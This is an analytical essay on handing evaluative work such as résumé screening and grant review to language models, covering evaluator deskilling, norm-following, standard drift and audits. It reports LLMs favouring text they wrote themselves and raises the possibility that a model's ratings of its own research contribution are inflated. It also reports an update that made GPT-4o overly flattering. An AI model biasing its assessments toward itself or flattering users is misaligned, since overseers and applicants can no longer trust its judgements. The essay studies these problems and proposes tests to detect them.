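Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had LLMs choose between résumés with comparable content, some written by people and some by various models. The LLMs consistently preferred the résumés they had written themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. If 20 of every 100 self-written résumés made the shortlist, about 25 to 32 of every 100 written with the employer's model would. The gap was largest in business fields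 such as sales and accounting.

Better prose alone probably does not explain the models' preference. The researchers controlled for the quality of the content, though this is hard to do perfectly. Stronger evidence is that the models also preferred their own résumés to those by other models. If they were rewarding only quality, they should have agreed on which model writes best.

An auditor reading one of the winning résumés would see a clear, relevant document and a high score. The bias shows up only when someone compares many résumés by who or what wrote them, which employers don't usually know. They could test for it by having several models rewrite 50 old applications without changing the facts, then scoring all the versions. Xu and colleagues cut the bias by more than half with simple measures that target a model's ability to recognise its own text.

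AI models can also be used to judge their own work outside hiring. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made these ratings. A model's preference for résumés it wrote doesn't show that it will exaggerate its role in a research project. A constant bias would also have inflated the figures for both months, so it couldn't easily explain such a steep rise. But readers can't rule out that bias affected the size of each figure. An outside group or another company's model could check this by rating a sample of the same work.

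### Evaluators who lose practice

The last effect is on the people who are supposed to catch a model's mistakes. The best-known recent evidence is a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

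The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it is striking that the rate fell within months. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and the doctors' workload may have changed as well. The result fits a loss of skill, but the doctors could also have got used to the machine and paid less attention without it, which they might recover from quickly.

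Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of a related problem, that people learn less when AI does the work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface did much better than the control group during practice but scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

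None of these people were judging merit, and the colonoscopy result probably applies only in part to people who do. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a fast perceptual skill, which may fade sooner than the ability to assess a research plan. A professor who sits on a grant panel twice a year also keeps practising by reviewing papers and supervising students. A programme officer who spends every day confirming a model's rejections is at greater risk of losing the skill, because those confirmations may be the only evaluating they do.

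The experiments on learning seem more relevant to newcomers. New officers traditionally learn to recognise a weak methods section by reading a lot of them. If triage removes the weak proposals first, or officers always see a score before the text, they may never develop their own judgement. No study of recruiters or grant reviewers seems to have measured this yet.

A loss of skill would also be harder to notice in evaluative work. Hospitals can count adenomas, but funders have no equivalent count of good proposals recognised. They could track how often officers overrule the model, but a fall in that number would be ambiguous. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 20 of 300 proposals and an officer reinstates 12 of them. Two years later, the same officer reinstates only 6. The officer may have got worse at spotting mistakes, or the vendor may have improved the model so that it makes only 10, of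 which the officer still catches 60%. The funder's records would look the same in both cases.

A funder could tell them apart by keeping a fixed set of old proposals that several experienced reviewers have discussed in detail, and having its officers assess a few each year without any score from the model. The reviewers' discussions would list the strengths and weaknesses that careful readers found, though they wouldn't provide a correct answer. If officers who used to notice a missing fallback plan stop noticing it, they have lost some of their ability to assess proposals, which the funder could not have detected by counting overrides.

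## Whether a standard survives when a model applies it

Testing officers on old proposals can show whether they still notice a missing fallback plan, but not whether the funder as a whole still applies the standard it announced. This is partly because applying the standard "excellent and feasible research" could mean at least five different things.

- Outcomes match. The model keeps and removes roughly the same proposals as the panel would.
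- Verdicts respond to the right reasons. A proposal gets a low feasibility score because its plan depends on a partner who hasn't agreed to take part, and not because its authors work at a little-known university.
- The model handles new cases in the spirit of the standard, including kinds of project that nobody had in mind when writing the rubric.
- People can contest and revise the standard. An applicant can argue that the funder has misread "feasible", and the funder can change its reading.
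- Someone is committed to it. Somebody at the funder thinks feasible research is worth paying for, and would act if the system stopped selecting it.

A funder can keep some items on this list and lose others. A model that looked only at applicants' universities might match the panel's decisions fairly well, but for the wrong reason. A funder with erratic reviewers but a good appeals committee has a standard that people can contest, even if its outcomes vary. People who disagree about delegation often have different items in mind.

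### Can an optimised system follow a norm?

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that LLMs can't be governed by norms. A norm, such as not asserting something without enough evidence, differs from a rule that can be listed, such as "do not output X", because it also covers situations that nobody thought to list. Sarma's first premise is that a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as fixed, whatever it could gain by crossing them, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one.

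The second premise concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train LLMs. People rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a single score, and training then pushes the LLM towards high-scoring outputs. Sarma argues that a system trained this way will trade away any value, for example by giving up 100 points of accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction, and that it refuses requests only because refusals score highly.

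The argument is weakest where it infers how the trained system works from how it was trained. When an LLM scores a proposal, it generates words from its trained weights and doesn't calculate a reward. Only experiments can show whether the model treats some boundaries as fixed. Natural selection also favours something close to a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced people, who Sarma accepts can follow norms.

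Even if Sarma is right, the argument is only a limited objection to scoring for excellence, because applying that standard involves trading one quality against another. A panel may reasonably accept a slightly weaker method for a much more original idea. The argument matters more for limits such as "never reject a proposal for a flaw it doesn't have".

Sarma also claims that outside observation can show that a system lacks the necessary mechanism but never that it has one, so flattery and invented citations count against LLMs while good behaviour can't count in their favour. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, objects to this kind of reasoning, in which someone decides in advance that a certain kind of being can't have an ability, then reclassifies what would normally be evidence of it as imitation. When New Caledonian crows made tools, for example, sceptics put it down to instinct, then to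 conditioned reflexes, then to a narrow adaptation. Gilestro asks sceptics to specify beforehand a practical test that would change their minds and that they would also accept for people.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make a similar complaint about "Justaism", the habit of dismissing LLMs as "just" next-token predictors without specifying what they lack. Their complaint applies to the argument that an LLM only takes a random walk through probable words.

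These replies shift the burden of proof, but they don't show that a given model applies a given standard. Gilestro argues only that LLM-based systems are intelligent, meaning that they achieve goals flexibly in many environments, and treats agency and consciousness as separate questions. These arguments leave open who is committed to the standard.

Gilestro treats objections to how a system reached a result as a warning sign, though not a conclusive one. But such objections are often fair for institutional decisions. A human reviewer who picked the right proposals by looking at the letterheads wouldn't be applying the standard either, so this objection applies equally to people and models.

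### Judging each case on its merits

Reuben Binns defends human involvement in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) by appealing to individual justice, the idea that an institution should assess each case on its own merits. An algorithm generalises from other cases, so on his view only human judgement can provide individual justice.

The contrast between people and algorithms is the weakest part of the argument. Experienced reviewers also generalise from earlier proposals, and an LLM can take in details of a 20-page proposal that a ten-variable formula would miss. But noticing a detail is different from realising that it should change how to interpret the standard. Kant distinguished determining judgement, which applies a concept one already has, from reflecting judgement, which starts from a particular case and looks for a concept to fit it. A panel might read the proposal on news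 in a small language and realise that "feasible" should allow a year for collecting data.

Human reviewers carry an insight from one proposal to the next without being told to. An LLM could suggest the same insight if asked, but a typical scoring system assesses each proposal in a separate run, so the insight can't affect the next assessment unless somebody rewrites the prompt. The philosopher van Grunsven (2026) has a related worry about courts. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, she argues that AI disrupts law's ability to help people see morally important things they had overlooked.

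### Choices with no best answer

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some choices are hard because neither option is better and they aren't equal either. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) illustrates this with a choice between becoming a musician and an accountant. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were equal, an extra $500 a year would make accounting the better choice. But the extra money might not make it better, and in that case the careers weren't equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". On her view, careful reasoning can't find the right answer because there isn't one, and the person has to commit to one of the options, for example by becoming someone who puts art before security.

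Two grant proposals could be on a par in the same way, one more original and the other more rigorous. A single scale can't express this. If both score 7.4 and the more original one then gets a slightly better data plan, it has to score higher than the other, although a panel might still think that neither is better.

Kozlovski concludes that delegating hard choices to AI means giving up the power to shape who we are. This conclusion relies on three premises: that some options are on a par, that choosing between them takes a commitment, and that nobody can delegate that commitment. Philosophers dispute the first, since "better" may just be vague. The third is weaker for institutions, because they always act through delegates. A funder could decide to favour originality when proposals are on a par, publish that decision and have a model apply it. The commitment would still be the funder's.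 If the funder never makes that decision and assumes the model's ranking has discovered which proposal is better, it has made no commitment.

The legal scholar Eric Posner also wants people to settle close cases, but for a different reason. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes him on judging: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A coin flip expresses no commitment, so his reason here is that he wants someone to argue with.

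Critics of computers have long feared that calculation would replace judgement. Hannah Arendt wrote that the officials who planned the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated", and Joseph Weizenbaum took up the contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). One reply is that calculation can't replace judgement because it has no purpose until people give it one.

This is true, but it doesn't show that the institution is committed to the criterion the model applies. A staff member who asks for a feasibility score without defining "feasible" still supplies the purpose of sorting proposals, and the institution can be committed to that purpose alone.

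### Giving reasons in public

*Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated*, which Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave submitted to the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, starts from the principle that public servants should be objective, open and accountable, and should show leadership. It argues that algorithmic bias threatens objectivity and opaque systems threaten openness, which in turn makes it harder for officials to account for decisions and to lead.

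The claim that automating a value judgement makes it less transparent is the objection's most doubtful premise, because a funder can publish its prompt and rubric, while many panels deliberate in private. The objection still applies to prompts that leave "feasible" undefined.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons accept that AI could make judges faster and more consistent. But they argue that judges' standing depends partly on their role as reason-givers, and that opaque systems that reduce the need to explain decisions would weaken that standing. A judge who gives a reason also comes under pressure to follow it in the next case, or to explain why that case is different. An LLM can write a fluent reason for one proposal and contradict it in the next, and nobody will challenge the contradiction unless someone compares the two. People can therefore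 contest a standard only if someone at the institution is bound by the reasons the institution gives.

### From equitable to codified justice

An institution can also adapt a standard to suit the tool. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgement, from codified justice, which favours standardised procedures. Codified justice predates AI, as US sentencing guidelines show. But AI makes it cheaper and makes it appear impartial, so they expect the balance to shift towards it.

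Re and Solow-Niederman think that new technology can change the law's values as well as its rules. If machines handle measurable facts well, a requirement that a murderer acted with a "malignant heart" begins to look inefficient, and legislators may replace it with something a machine can check. An article in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, applies the idea to football. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but it is only advisory for penalties, where referees have traditionally used a sense of fairness as well as the rules. Relying on video could gradually lead referees to decide penalties by the rules alone.

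The same could happen at a funder. Suppose its model detects preliminary results reliably but judges fallback plans inconsistently. After two rounds, staff rewrite the guidance so that "feasible" means having data and preliminary results. The model and the reviewers then agree more often, because both are applying an easier criterion. A trial would record this as an improvement, even though the funder has dropped part of its standard.

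LLMs weaken one part of this argument, because they can apply vague words without an institution codifying them first. Yet a model may apply an open standard in a codified way. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as students had done, whereas the judges did the reverse. Changing the prompt didn't make it behave like the judges. Newer models may differ. One could also argue that GPT-4o was the better judge, but that depends on whether sympathy should count in an appeal, which no experiment can settle.

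### Institutions that stop changing

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the most sweeping version of the institutional argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, not an organisation such as a hospital. They argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from each other, and that institutions then lose the ability to adapt.

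One of their examples of adapting is the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to defeat polio and, once the vaccine had succeeded, turned to birth defects and premature birth. If the charity had picked projects with a model trained on its past grants, the model would have kept favouring polio research until somebody intervened. The charity changed its purpose because people inside it could see that the old one no longer made sense.

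Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions were already fragile and often ineffective, and don't claim that removing AI would fix them. They respond to Schmitz and Bryson's framework for accountable use by arguing that such safeguards rarely survive pressure to save money or finish quickly. The officer with 72 seconds per file is a good example.

Their weakest premise is that the harm comes from the design of AI systems and so occurs even in the best deployments. The argument covers everything from facial recognition to chatbots, so one well-run system that left an institution's expertise and debates intact would refute it. The voice interviews in which recruiters kept the hiring decision might be such a system, but that experiment measured hiring outcomes, not the effect on the organisation's expertise or debates. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that institutions under pressure tend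 to use AI in ways that stop them revising their standards.

### Human standards drift too

People's standards sometimes change without anyone deciding to change them, but these arguments tend to compare AI with a panel that applies a stable standard and revises it only for good reasons. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked people to decide which research proposals were ethical. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people started rejecting ambiguous ones they would have accepted before. The participants weren't experienced reviewers, but a grant panel might similarly start to treat average proposals as weak if a model removes the weakest ones first. A model that scores each proposal in a separate run wouldn't drift this way.

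Drift is also harder to investigate in human panels than in models. A funder can change the applicant's university, rerun the model and see whether the verdict changes, all in an afternoon. It can't reconvene last year's panel to run the same test. Panel members can explain their decision, but they may leave out what influenced them.

A human panel can contest and revise a standard more easily than a model can. If a new member objects that the others always favour projects with preliminary results, the others may change their minds immediately. Panels also usually drift from a standard in different ways, whereas a change to a vendor's model can affect all its customers on the same day.

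### Silent amendment

When a vendor updates a model, the standard an institution actually applies can change even though the call, the rubric, the prompt and the cut-off stay the same. This is a silent amendment, because nobody with authority over the standard decided to change it.

Suppose a new version of the model scores every proposal half a point lower than the old one, and the cut-off is five. If 90 of 1,000 proposals used to score between 5.0 and 5.5, the funder will now reject those 90 as well. The ranking hasn't changed, and the old and new scores correlate perfectly, so a funder that checks only the correlation will conclude that the update made no difference.

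In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same opinion survey to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version answered about 98% of the questions and the June version about 22%. A customer who relied on GPT-4 for opinions would have been using a very different system under the same name three months later.

A better-known case, closer to evaluation, began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company started withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's usual evaluations had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Anyone who asked ChatGPT that week whether a proposal was excellent may have received a more favourable answer than a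 week earlier. Neither case includes data on an institution's decisions, so they show that silent amendments can happen but not how often they affect applicants.

Vendors often let customers stay on a dated model version for a time, which postpones the problem until the vendor retires that version. The funder can then run the old and new versions several times on a fixed set of old proposals. The set has to be fairly large because, if an update reverses 2% of verdicts, 50 randomly chosen proposals have a 36% chance of including none of those affected, compared with 2% for 200 proposals. If verdicts do change, whoever is responsible for the standard should decide whether to accept the new version, as they would for a proposed new rubric.

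### Testing one criterion

One criterion in the robustness rubric is that a proposal should explain what the team will do if it loses something it depends on. A funder could test this criterion for most of the five kinds of survival.

| What should survive | Test | What the test leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching outcomes | Compare the model's ratings with those of two panels that work separately | Whether the panels are right |
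| The right reasons | Remove the fallback plan from some proposals and change only the university's name in others | Whether the model reacts to features nobody thought to vary |
| New cases | Have panel members write unusual proposals and rate them without seeing the model's verdicts | What to do when the panel is split |
| Contest and revision | Submit trial appeals, some justified and some not, and reword the criterion | Whether real applicants will know enough to appeal |
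| Commitment | None for the model; look at what people at the funder do | Their motives |

The comparison needs two panels because a model's agreement with one panel is hard to interpret alone. If the panels agree with each other on 80% of proposals, a model that agrees with one of them on 78% is doing about as well as another panel would. A model that agrees with that panel on 95% has probably learned the panel's peculiarities.

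The edited proposals are the easiest test to run and probably the most informative. The rating should fall when the funder removes the fallback plan and stay the same when it changes only the university. The funder should also try a plan that repeats "risk mitigation" but contains no alternative, since a model might be responding to the phrase.

Panel members should write the proposals for new cases after the funder has fixed the model's version, so that the model can't have seen them in training. One proposal might describe a team that will lose access to its archive if a war spreads, and plans to photograph everything in the first month. That is a fallback plan, though it doesn't resemble the usual paragraph about alternative suppliers. The panel's reasons matter more than its ratings here, because they show how the members understand the spirit of the criterion.

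Trial appeals test the institution more than the model. If the funder upholds justified and unjustified appeals equally often, it isn't examining the verdicts. To test whether the model applies a revised standard, the board could decide that publishing a dataset early also counts as a fallback, then check whether ratings rise for proposals that do this and stay the same for the rest.

People show their commitment to a criterion by what they do when applying it is burdensome. Suppose the tests reveal that the model ignores fallback plans, and fixing this would mean having people read 300 more proposals. A board that pays for the reading, or openly drops the criterion, has made a decision about its standard. If it keeps the model and leaves the call for proposals unchanged, the call still lists a criterion that is no longer applied.
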